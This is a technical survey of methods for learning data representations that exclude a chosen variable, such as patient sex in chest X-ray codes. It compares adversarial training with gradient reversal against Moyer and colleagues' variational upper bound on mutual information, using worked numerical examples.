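# Adversarial Training and Variational Penalties for Learning Invariant Representations

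## What it means to remove a variable from a representation

An invariant representation is an encoding of data from which nobody can recover some chosen variable, while the rest of the content stays usable. Suppose a hospital wants to give outside developers its chest X-rays as short lists of numbers instead of images. The developers should be able to use those numbers to train a disease classifier, but not to work out a patient's sex. Researchers have worked on this problem for more than a decade, mostly with neural networks, and still disagree about how to solve it and how to check whether a solution works.

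Let x be the input (the X-ray), c the variable to be removed (sex) and y the task label (a collapsed lung, say). An encoder is a network that maps x to a code z, which may contain a few dozen or several hundred numbers. If the encoder adds noise, each x gives a distribution of codes, q(z|x). The code is invariant to c when z and c are statistically independent, so that the codes of women have exactly the same distribution as the codes of men. Under this strict condition, as *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) points out, any prediction that a network computes from the code is also independent of c, so the hospital does not need to supervise what the developers build.

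Deleting c from the data does not remove it from the representation. A table of loan applicants without a column for race still has ZIP codes and surnames, which Du, Yang and colleagues (2019) list as proxies for race in *Fairness in Deep Learning*. An X-ray has no such column to delete. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple logistic regression to the internal features of a model that had learned from X-rays without any demographic labels. On 480 images balanced by sex, age and race, the regression identified sex with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There is usually no single proxy to remove, either. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) could barely predict race from body-mass index alone (0.55), yet their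 image models scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index.

### Where the problem comes up

The best-known use of removing a variable is fairness. Cerrato and colleagues describe a trusted regulator who sees the sensitive variable, produces the codes and passes them to a company that never sees it. This also protects privacy in that the company cannot infer the sensitive variable, but it does not hide whether a given patient's record was in the training data. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the sex, race and age information that a linear classifier could read from X-ray features. With one encoder, the gap in missed diagnoses between patients under 40 and the reference age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054. An attack that guesses whose records were in the training data worked as well as before.

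In domain adaptation, c is the source of the data, such as a hospital. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that disease classifiers can use the hospital as a shortcut. A shortcut learned at one hospital may be useless at another, so an encoder that removes information about the hospital should generalize better.

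The oldest version of the problem is batch correction in the sciences, where c is the scanner or laboratory batch and contaminates measurements that researchers want to pool. The traditional remedy is to "regress out" the unwanted factor. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, object that researchers must then observe the same factors again for every later analysis. An invariant encoder avoids this because it needs c only during training.

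### Measuring dependence in nats

Take a hundred patients and a code with a single binary digit.

| | z = 0 | z = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Men | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The entropy H(c) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) measures uncertainty about c. Before the code z is known, the two values of c are equally likely, so H(c) = ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Once z is known, one of the two values is 80% likely, and the entropy drops to 0.50 nats. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mutual information I(z;c), the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about c.

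The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence leads to the same figure. It measures how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. It is not a true distance, since swapping p and q generally changes the value. Let p be the table above, with cells 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and let q be the table that independence would give, with 0.25 in every cell. Then KL(p ‖ q) = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) defines mutual information as the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. I(z;c) is therefore zero exactly when z and c are independent.

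The mutual information I(z;c) cannot exceed the entropy of c, so for a balanced binary variable it is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Values well below this maximum can still matter. In the table, I(z;c) is only 28% of the maximum, yet an observer can guess sex correctly from the code 80% of the time. In a similar table with a 60–40 split, I(z;c) would be just 0.02 nats.

Foresti and colleagues also state that processing a code further never adds information about c, and that recoding it one-to-one never removes any. Rotating or scrambling the numbers therefore leaves the information about c intact. To remove it, the encoder has to give the same code to patients who were distinguishable, or add enough noise to hide the difference between them.

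### One objective, and a term nobody can compute

Nearly every method trains its encoder to minimise some version of

task loss + λ × D(z, c)

where D is a measure of dependence between code and variable, and λ sets how much task performance the user will give up to reduce it. Moyer and colleagues put I(z;c) itself in the place of D. The trade is often unavoidable: if a disease is more common in men, a code that determined the disease exactly would carry some information about sex.

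I(z;c) is hard to compute because it depends on the overall density of the codes and the density within each sex, while a noisy encoder supplies q(z|x) for one image at a time. The overall density, called the aggregated posterior q(z), is the average of q(z|x) over the dataset. With 100,000 X-rays, it is a mixture of 100,000 overlapping distributions. The integrals over its logarithm have no closed form, and the mixture changes with every training step.

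Estimating the densities from sampled codes becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if each coordinate has range A and the density has features of width a, an accurate estimate in K dimensions needs far more than (A/a)^K samples. For a code of thirty numbers, the size that Moyer and colleagues used, (A/a)^K exceeds a billion even when the features are half as wide as the range. Even an unbiased estimate of the density gives a biased estimate of mutual information, because mutual information is a nonlinear function of the density. Abdelaleem and colleagues show that neural estimators can do much better when the dependence is confined to a few hidden dimensions, but Foresti and colleagues compared several families of estimator and found that none performed best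 in every case.

Two well-known negative results on estimating mutual information matter less when c is binary, because I(z;c) is then at most 0.69 nats. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the distribution, no high-confidence lower bound from N samples can exceed the order of ln N. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that the existing variational lower bounds, which replace an unknown distribution with a learned one, have high bias or high variance when the true value is large. Both results matter more for I(z;x), the information that the code holds about the whole image, which can be many times larger than I(z;c).

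### The variational autoencoder

Much of the work on invariance builds on the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which learns codes without any labels. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, lay out the standard design. For each input the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every coordinate of the code, and it draws z from the corresponding normal distribution. A second network, the decoder p(x|z), tries to rebuild the input from z. Training maximises

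E[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the expectation runs over codes drawn from q(z|x). This quantity is never greater than ln p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the data, which is why it goes by the name of evidence lower bound.

The first part, the reconstruction term, rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild the image. The KL term pulls every q(z|x) towards a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution, and each coordinate contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to this penalty and carries no information about the image. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for a particular image adds about 3.8 nats to the penalty for that image.

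Gradient descent cannot differentiate directly through a random draw. The reparameterisation trick solves this by writing the draw as z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. All the randomness is then in ε, which does not depend on the network, so the gradients for μ and σ can be computed as usual.

The weight β multiplies the KL term. A value of 1 gives the plain VAE, and a larger value gives the beta-VAE, whose code carries less information about the input and reconstructs it less faithfully. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) uses the identity that the KL term, averaged over the data, equals I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). The first term is the information that the code carries about the input, and the second is the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior, so a larger β penalizes both more heavily.

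That sum does not include c. A higher β limits the total information in the code, and the code keeps whatever most improves the reconstruction. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, observed this in a simplified model of small white shapes on a black background, as they slowly raised the amount of information the code could carry. At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only the position of the shape. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the identity of the shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Encoding sex would take at most 0.69 nats, and sex plausibly affects a good deal of a chest X-ray, so a tight bottleneck may well keep it. A method that aims at invariance therefore has to include c in its objective.

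### Checking what is left

Researchers cannot compute I(z;c) in practice, so they test whether c has been removed by trying to predict it from z. After training the encoder, they freeze it, compute z for people whose c is known, and train a new classifier to predict c from z. They then test this classifier, called a post-hoc probe, on people who were not in its training data. Leakage is how much better than chance the probe predicts c.

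Chance level depends on the score. For accuracy, it is the share of the largest class. About 59% of the images in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, show men, so a probe that ignores the code and always predicts "male" is right about 59% of the time. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) trained disease classifiers on this collection and probed their frozen features for sex. The probe's accuracy was 86.2% after ordinary training, 85.95% after a standard form of adversarial training and 82.5% after the paper's own method, which penalises correlation between disease features and demographic ones. All three are more than twenty points above chance level.

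The other common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 whatever the ratio of women to men, which makes results easier to compare across datasets. The one-digit code in the table above scores 0.80.

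A probe that predicts a variable well proves that the representation still contains information about it, but a poor score may only mean that the probe is too weak. In Askari and Golnari's study, linear erasure on one set of features lowered a linear probe's AUROC for sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still scored 0.994 on the erased features.

A representation can also leak a variable that the classifier doesn't use. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a disease classifier relies on sex or race, because its final layer may weight the features in a way that ignores that information. This distinction offers little protection to the hospital that hands over its codes, because it cannot control which final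 layer the developers train.

### Where researchers part ways

The phrase "adversarial training" has two meanings. The perhaps more familiar one comes from research on robustness, where it means training a classifier on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail, such as photographs with imperceptible changes to their pixels. This kind of training doesn't involve a variable c. In research on invariance, the adversary is a classifier trained alongside the encoder to predict c from z, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. Du and colleagues use the phrase in this second sense.

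Some researchers train the encoder against an adversary, usually by reversing the adversary's gradient on its way to the encoder, and measure dependence by how badly the adversary predicts c. Moyer and colleagues called adversarial training unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive, and proposed a variational upper bound on I(z;c) that the encoder can minimise directly. Others use neither approach. They compare the codes of the groups with kernel distances, build encoders whose densities they can calculate exactly, or make the codes so coarse that their information content is easy to measure. Researchers disagree about whether an adversary's failure means that c is gone, and whether adversarial training stays stable on data with thousands of dimensions. They also disagree about how biased the estimators are for total correlation, a penalty on dependence among the code's own coordinates,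 and whether a heavier penalty removes c or just whatever information is easiest to lose. For the hospital, the more practical questions are how much diagnostic accuracy it would give up and whether its patients would be treated more fairly in return.

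## The case for training against an adversary

A post-hoc probe measures leakage after training. Adversarial training runs a similar classifier during training and changes the encoder whenever that classifier does well. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, describe the adversary as an adaptive measure of dependence. Researchers don't have to choose a formula for the dependence between z and c in advance, because a neural network can search the codes for any pattern that predicts c. Edwards and Storkey trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 trained the coordinates of a code to be unpredictable from one another.

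In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue for the method with an example similar to the hospital one. A data owner sells codes to a vendor without knowing how the vendor will use them. In training, the task classifier represents a vendor that cares only about accuracy, and the adversary represents one that wants to discriminate. The owner wants the strongest possible adversary, because a weak one would make the codes look safer than they are.

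### One training step

The usual form of the method comes from domain adaptation. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, connect the encoder to two classifiers, one for y and one for c. Let L_y be the loss of the task classifier and L_c the loss of the adversary, both cross-entropies. The three networks then play a minimax game over one expression:

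min over encoder and task classifier, max over adversary: L_y − λ L_c

The adversary affects only L_c, so it makes the expression large by predicting c well, which makes L_c small. The encoder affects both losses and has to keep L_y low while pushing L_c up.

A step begins with a batch of X-rays. The encoder turns them into codes, both classifiers make their predictions, and backpropagation computes how each parameter affects each loss. With learning rate μ, and with φ, ψ and θ for the parameters of the adversary, the task classifier and the encoder, the updates are

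φ ← φ − μ ∂L_c/∂φ

ψ ← ψ − μ ∂L_y/∂ψ

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_c/∂θ)

The first two are ordinary gradient descent. The third differs only in the minus sign in front of λ. With a plus sign, the encoder would help the adversary.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer to supply that minus sign, which standard software does not produce by itself. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no parameters to learn. It leaves the code unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass.

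Suppose the code is a single number z and the adversary estimates the probability that a patient is female as σ(wz), where σ is the logistic function and w = 1. If a woman's X-ray has z = 1, the estimate is 0.73. Raising either w or z slightly would reduce the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.27 per unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, the adversary raises w to 1.027. If the code could move freely, the reversed gradient with λ = 1 would lower z to 0.973, which for a given w brings the estimate closer to 0.5. A man's code at z = −1 would move up for the same reason, bringing the two groups' codes closer together.

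At λ = 0 the adversary has no influence on the encoder. Ganin and colleagues raise this weight gradually during training, using λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. The weight reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. Starting low limits the adversary's influence on the encoder while the adversary is still mostly untrained, and the schedule does not slow the adversary's own training.

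Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) found it critical to raise λ slowly from 0 when training *Fader Networks*, a system that edits attributes of face photographs. They increased it to only 0.0001 over 500,000 iterations. Without this schedule, the adversary's loss disturbed the encoder too much, even when λ was low.

Other researchers alternate, updating the adversary on one batch and the encoder on the next. Edwards and Storkey do this because training the adversary to its optimum before every encoder step is unrealistic. They warn that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. They also tried freezing the adversary when its accuracy was above 90% and the encoder's side when that accuracy was below 60%, which sometimes helped. Keeping the two sides balanced becomes a serious problem on high-dimensional data.

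### What the encoder is minimising

Mutual information does not appear in the minimax game, but it is easy to recover. Start from

I(z;c) = H(c) − H(c|z)

where H(c|z) is the uncertainty about c that remains once z is known. The data fix H(c), so lowering I(z;c) means raising H(c|z). Computing H(c|z) would require the true probabilities p(c|z), which nobody has. The adversary supplies estimates of them, a(c|z), and its expected loss splits into two parts:

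L_c = −E[ln a(c|z)] = H(c|z) + E[KL(p(c|z) ‖ a(c|z))]

The KL term is never negative, so L_c is an upper limit on H(c|z), and

I(z;c) ≥ H(c) − L_c

Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018) derive their adversary from this bound in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*. The gap between the two sides of the bound equals the adversary's error, measured as a KL divergence.

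In the earlier example of a hundred patients with one-digit codes, 80% of those with each digit are the same sex, and I(z;c) is 0.19 nats. The bound depends on the probability the adversary assigns to the more common sex for each digit.

| Adversary's probability | L_c | Lower bound on I(z;c) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.93 | −0.24 |

Only the adversary with the correct probabilities reaches the true value. The overconfident adversary makes the same guess about each patient's sex, but its bound is too loose to be useful.

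Pushing down a lower bound normally guarantees nothing about the quantity above it. If the adversary never changed, the encoder could lower the bound just by moving the codes to places where the adversary is wrong. The adversary's own updates are supposed to prevent this by raising the bound again. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, prove that with unlimited capacity the best adversary outputs exactly p(c|z). The bound then equals I(z;c), and the encoder minimises

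H(y|z) + λ I(z;c)

up to a constant. This is the general objective of invariant learning, with mutual information as the measure of dependence. The encoder also receives the right gradient. At the adversary's optimum, a small change in the adversary does not alter L_c to first order, so the reversed gradient is the gradient of λ I(z;c).

Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. If c is unrelated to the task, as lighting is to the identity of the person in a photograph, the encoder can satisfy both terms at once and λ hardly matters. If c and y are related, as sex and disease often are, improving one term worsens the other, and λ sets the trade-off between them.

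In practice, an adversary has limited capacity and lags behind the encoder's updates, so a newly trained probe may still be able to predict c from the representation. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports this for a plain logistic regression.

### Guarantees for classifiers that do not exist yet

An adversary that guesses sex from codes can be scored by the share of women it labels "woman" minus the share of men it labels "woman". Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible score on a set of codes is an upper limit on how much the positive rate of any yes-or-no classifier using those codes can differ between women and men. This matters to anyone who gives codes to others.

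To prove this, suppose a developer's classifier flags 30% of women and 20% of men. An adversary could copy the classifier, answer "woman" for every flagged patient, and score 0.10. The best adversary scores at least as much. So if the best possible score is 0.03, no developer can build a classifier with a gap above three percentage points, even on purpose. But the hospital sees only the score of the adversary it trained, which may be lower than the best possible one. Madras and colleagues therefore give their adversary the whole code instead of just the classifier's predictions, because more input makes it stronger.

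Ganin and colleagues rely on an older domain adaptation theorem, which bounds a classifier's error in a new domain, such as a second hospital. The bound is the sum of the classifier's error in the first domain, a distance between the two domains' codes, and terms for sample size and for the error of the best single classifier across both domains. They estimate the distance as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of the adversary, a classifier that predicts the domain. The estimate is 0 when the adversary does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right, so an encoder that defeats the adversary reduces the distance. The bound is of little use if no single classifier works well in both hospitals.

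### What the adversary does not need

The basic system never reconstructs the X-ray, so it needs no decoder. Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, suspected that methods based on variational autoencoders would be harder to scale because they train a decoder along with the encoder. An adversary can also work on top of a model that is already trained. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) keeps a large pathology encoder frozen and trains only a small network on its output, with one classifier for the disease and another for the hospital, whose gradient is reversed.

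Researchers who want a decoder can still add one. Lample and colleagues give their decoder the code and the attributes separately. The adversary keeps the attributes out of the code, so the decoder has to take them from its second input. A user can then change "no glasses" to "glasses" and get an edited photograph. Wang and colleagues combine an adversary with a variational autoencoder in the same way. In principle, storing c in the code is wasteful when the decoder receives c directly, but in their experiments, giving the decoder c did not achieve sufficient invariance on its own.

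The method also makes no assumption about how the codes are distributed. The adversary needs only samples of z with the matching values of c, so the encoder can be deterministic, and the method requires no formula for q(z|x) and no prior on the codes.

The variable c can take many values or be continuous. If c is age, for example, the adversary outputs a probability density, and the derivation above still holds with integrals in place of sums. Xie and colleagues allow for this in theory but test only discrete variables, and they credit Gilles Louppe and colleagues with a 2016 adversarial method for continuous ones. An adversary that outputs only a single best guess of age and is trained with squared error can detect that average age varies with z, but it misses codes that reveal only how widely ages are spread.

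Xie and colleagues argue against other penalties mainly because of the computation they require. Many of these penalties, including the kernel distance MMD, compare two distributions at a time, so a variable with n values requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 10 for five lighting conditions and 4,950 for a hundred scanners. If c is a structure such as the parse tree of a sentence, the number of possible values is itself exponential. One adversary with n outputs handles all the discrete values together. *ATLAS* (2026), a method for recommending items in domains it has not seen, uses a single classifier this way to align several training domains.

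The mathematical reason is that

I(z;c) = Σ p(c) KL(p(z|c) ‖ q(z))

which compares the codes of each group with the pooled codes, and so has n terms instead of n(n − 1)/2. A kernel penalty could make the same n comparisons. The cost argument therefore counts against pairwise penalties, and not against kernel distances as such.

The adversary may not need many labels either. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, predicted income from census data and trained the adversary on between 500 and 4,000 people whose sex was known. In most cases 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough to change the fairness of the predictions significantly. The data were 67% male, and training the adversary on equal numbers of women and men narrowed the gaps between their predictions much more and gave steadier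 results over ten runs, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Beutel and colleagues measured gaps in the predictions and did not probe the codes, so their result does not show that 500 labels are enough to remove c.

Researchers who cannot balance the data can reweight the loss. *Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs* (2026) does this for an elbow-fracture classifier so that the larger of two image collections does not dominate the adversary's signal.

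### Early results

The first experiments were small by current standards. Edwards and Storkey tested their method on census and hospital readmission data. It did better than an earlier method, which grouped people into fair clusters, for most of the trade-offs they tried between accuracy and discrimination. They also taught a network to remove text from photographs of faces without showing it the same photograph both with and without text.

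Ganin and colleagues trained a digit classifier on synthetic images of numbers and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Adversarial training closed almost 80% of the gap in accuracy between training on synthetic images alone and training on labelled photographs. The effect was slight on Amazon reviews, where their network beat the same network without an adversary on nine of twelve transfers between product types, but eight of those gains were under one percentage point.

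Xie and colleagues tried to encode photographs of 38 people without retaining information about the lighting. A logistic regression on the raw images identified the lighting 96% of the time and the person 78% of the time. With their codes, the lighting was identified 57% of the time and the person 89%. Codes from a variational autoencoder with an MMD penalty also reduced accuracy on the lighting to 57%, but accuracy on the person was only 85%. Random guessing among the five lighting conditions would be right 20% of the time, so both sets of codes still contained a good deal of information about the lighting.

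Lample and colleagues asked people whether edited faces were real photographs. Raters accepted as real 79% of the images in which the system had changed the mouth, compared with 11% for an earlier method and 93% for genuine photographs. They accepted only 31% of the images in which the system had changed the smile.

### Changing the encoder's target

An encoder trained simply to maximize the adversary's loss does best when the adversary is confidently wrong, but an observer who learned to reverse the adversary's answers could then recover c. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) gives a milder example, in which a variable has three possible values and the first is correct. One adversary outputs probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50, and another outputs 0.33 for each. Both give the correct value the same probability, so the loss doesn't favor the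 second, although the first is more informative.

Their encoder instead minimises KL(a(c|z) ‖ uniform), which pushes the adversary's output towards maximum entropy. This update does not use the true value of c, so the encoder can also learn from patients whose sex is unknown, although the adversary still needs labels. If the adversary is perfect, both objectives maximise H(c|z). Otherwise, the entropy of its outputs can be higher or lower than H(c|z), so the maximum-entropy objective no longer gives a lower bound on I(z;c).

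Lample and colleagues also change the target. For a binary c, they train the encoder to maximise the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong answer. This helps most when the adversary is nearly always right. If it is 99% sure of the correct answer, the gradient at its output has a size of 0.99, compared with 0.01 under plain gradient reversal. The encoder may still make the adversary confidently wrong.

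### Adversaries that know the label

When c and y are related, full independence can reduce accuracy more than a user wants. Madras and colleagues therefore give the adversary y as well as z when the goal is equalised odds, which means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates in both groups. The encoder then has to remove from the code only the information about sex that the diagnosis doesn't already provide. Their theorem extends to this case, where the best adversary's score limits the sum of the two groups' gap in false positive rates and their gap in false negative rates.

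Beutel and colleagues get a similar effect by choosing the adversary's data. When they trained it only on people with high incomes, the gap in correct predictions narrowed most for that group, and the same held for people with low incomes. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) presents a method for transferring a visual controller to a new environment. Its adversary receives each code together with the state of the system, so it compares images only under matching conditions.

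A conditional adversary gives the hospital weaker protection. If z and c are independent once y is known, I(z;c) can still be as large as I(y;c). Developers could then learn as much about a patient's sex from z as they could from the diagnosis.

### Learned estimators of mutual information

Ragonesi and colleagues replace the classifier with a critic, a network T(z,c) that takes a code and a value of c and outputs a number. They use the bound

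I(z;c) ≥ E_joint[T] − ln E_product[e^T]

The first average is over real pairs of z and c, and the second is over pairs in which c has been shuffled across the batch to break any dependence between the two. Training the critic to maximise the right-hand side gives an estimate of I(z;c), and the encoder then minimises that estimate.

They present this as an alternative to adversarial training, on the grounds that the critic measures information and does not compete with the encoder. They add that a critic can train to convergence at every step, whereas a fully trained adversary would leave the encoder with vanishing gradients. But their own objective is

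min over encoder and task classifier of { L_y + λ max over critic of [E_joint[T] − ln E_product[e^T]] }

which has the same structure as the game of Ganin and colleagues. The inner maximisation is there for the same reason, since a poor critic underestimates I(z;c) just as a poor adversary does.

The classifier is a special case of the critic, with T(z,c) = ln a(c|z) − ln p(c). For any z, the average of e^T over independent values of c is the sum of a(c|z), which is 1, so the second term of the bound is zero. The first term becomes H(c) − L_c, the adversary's bound. A critic can take more general forms, and it handles a continuous c without outputting a normalised density. But the gradient still vanishes when the codes separate the groups completely, because I(z;c) is then at its maximum and small movements of the codes do not change it, however well a network estimates it.

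### Recent reasons for choosing an adversary

Gradient reversal is still in common use. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) calls it the foundational strategy for adversarial fairness in speech. *Nephrobase Cell+* (2025), a large model of kidney cells, uses two classifiers with reversed gradients to make its representation independent of laboratory batch and assay type.

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, keep the adversary because it can stand in for classifiers that someone may later train on the codes. They attribute the weak privacy of earlier versions to adversaries and task classifiers learning at different speeds, and they change the training target. When c has many values, an encoder can raise the adversary's entropy by making it confuse values that are easy to confuse. Their "focal entropy" gives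 most weight to the values most similar to the true one, where the difference is harder to hide. In a test where c had a hundred values, their method reached 82% task accuracy, and an adversary recovered c 16% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. A maximum-entropy method leaked c equally often but reached only 71% task accuracy, and the standard reversed loss leaked c 80% of the time. Klein and Nabi took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

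*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives a practical reason. The model learns from a large number of artificial prediction tasks, each with a randomly chosen column of the table as c. Optimising a separate adversary for every task would take too much computation. A single classifier behind a gradient reversal layer can serve all of them, because the model receives the sensitive column as part of its input and the classifier predicts whichever column that is. The paper argues that reversal does not damage the whole representation, even though any column may be sensitive in some task, because the invariance is conditional and the reversed gradient penalises information only about the column marked as sensitive in the current task.

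## The case for a variational penalty

An adversary estimates I(z;c) from below, so a weak adversary makes the codes look more private than they are. Moyer and colleagues instead derive an upper bound on I(z;c) that contains no classifier for c, and they train the encoder to lower that bound directly. Their method also needs an extra network, but errors in that network make the codes look less private than they are.

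### Deriving the bound

The chain rule for mutual information splits what a code reveals about x and c together in two ways:

I(z;x) + I(z;c|x) = I(z;c) + I(z;x|c)

Here I(z;c|x) is what the code adds about a patient's sex for someone who already has the X-ray. This term is zero, because the encoder computes z from x alone and any noise it adds has nothing to do with the patient. That leaves

I(z;c) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|c)

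So the information about sex is everything the code reveals about the X-ray, minus what it would reveal to someone who already knew the patient's sex. Writing the second term as a difference of entropies, H(x|c) − H(x|z,c), gives

I(z;c) = I(z;x) − H(x|c) + H(x|z,c)

The last term depends on the true distribution of X-rays for a given code and sex, which nobody has. Moyer and colleagues replace it with a conditional decoder, a network p(x|z,c) that rebuilds the X-ray from the code and receives the patient's sex as a separate input. The decoder's expected loss, −E[ln p(x|z,c)], equals H(x|z,c) plus a KL divergence that measures the decoder's error. It can't be smaller than H(x|z,c), so the equation becomes an inequality. Since I(z;x) is the average KL divergence between q(z|x) and the aggregated posterior q(z), the full bound is

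I(z;c) ≤ E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z))] − E[ln p(x|z,c)] − H(x|c)

The first term measures how little the encoder compresses, and the second measures how badly the decoder reconstructs. The third, H(x|c), depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. But nobody knows its value for chest X-rays, so the hospital cannot calculate I(z;c) from its final training loss and still has to run a probe.

Moyer and colleagues mention a simpler bound that Jiaming Song and others proposed at about the same time. It keeps only a compression term, measured against a fixed prior. It has no unknown constant, so one can compute its value. But it is small only when the code holds little information about anything, because it has no reconstruction term to offset the useful content.

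A true cap on I(z;c) would be valuable to anyone who releases codes. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses a result by Gupta and colleagues that I(z;c) limits the gap in positive rates between groups for any classifier later trained on the codes. If c is binary and balanced, Pinsker's inequality gives a simple limit of √(2 I(z;c)) on the gap. A cap of 0.02 nats then guarantees a gap of at most 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 3 points would require a cap of 0.00045 nats, so even slight looseness in the bound would rule out that guarantee.

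### Why compression pushes c out

Suppose an X-ray contained only two facts, the patient's sex and whether a lung had collapsed, and suppose the two were independent and each split the patients evenly. Each fact is then worth 0.69 nats, and H(x|c) is 0.69 because only the lung is uncertain once the sex is known. With a perfect decoder, the bound is exact:

| What the code holds | I(z;x) | Reconstruction loss, with c given | I(z;c) |
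|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and lung | 1.39 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Sex only | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lung only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

Storing either fact adds 0.69 nats to the compression term. Storing the state of the lung offsets this by improving the reconstruction, but storing the sex doesn't, because the decoder already receives it as c. An encoder trained to compress will therefore drop sex first. In a plain beta-VAE, the decoder doesn't receive c, so the two facts are equally useful for reconstruction and compression gives no reason to drop one rather than the other. A plain beta-VAE can therefore keep sex even in a heavily compressed code.

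Moyer writes in *Notes on Non-adversarial Invariance*, an informal tutorial on the paper, that if you compress and reconstruct conditionally, "you will induce invariance to whatever you conditioned on". The variable c can be continuous or have many values, since it enters the method only as an input to the decoder. Real decoders are imperfect, though, and their errors loosen the bound.

The bound is also zero for the empty code in the last row of the table, so another term in the objective has to reward the encoder for keeping information about the lung.

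### Two training objectives

For an autoencoder, Moyer and colleagues start from E[ln p(x|c)] − λ I(z;c), where the first term asks for a good model of the data. They bound that term as in an ordinary variational autoencoder and assume that the prior on the codes is the same for every value of c. They call this assumption a "willful model misspecification", because an arbitrary encoder would not satisfy it, but it describes the codes they want. Combining the two bounds, they maximise

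(1 + λ) E[ln p(x|z,c)] − E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] − λ E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z))]

The weights on the two KL terms add up to 1 + λ, which is also the weight on reconstruction. If the aggregated posterior matched the prior exactly, the two KL terms would be equal, and the objective would be 1 + λ times that of an ordinary variational autoencoder whose decoder receives c, so λ would not affect the best solution. A conditional variational autoencoder therefore already minimises an upper bound on I(z;c), even if it wasn't designed to remove information about c. In practice λ does matter, partly because Moyer and colleagues have to approximate the second KL term.

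The supervised version has a task label y. It starts from the information bottleneck, an older method that keeps information about y while limiting information about x, and subtracts λ I(z;c). The network then maximises

E[ln p(y|z)] + λ E[ln p(x|z,c)] − (β + λ) E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z))]

where β is the weight on ordinary compression. Training involves an encoder, a task classifier and a decoder, all of which lower the same loss, so there is no inner game to keep in balance. The hospital can discard the decoder after training, but it does have to train one, and Moyer recommends an adversary when reconstruction fails or is too expensive.

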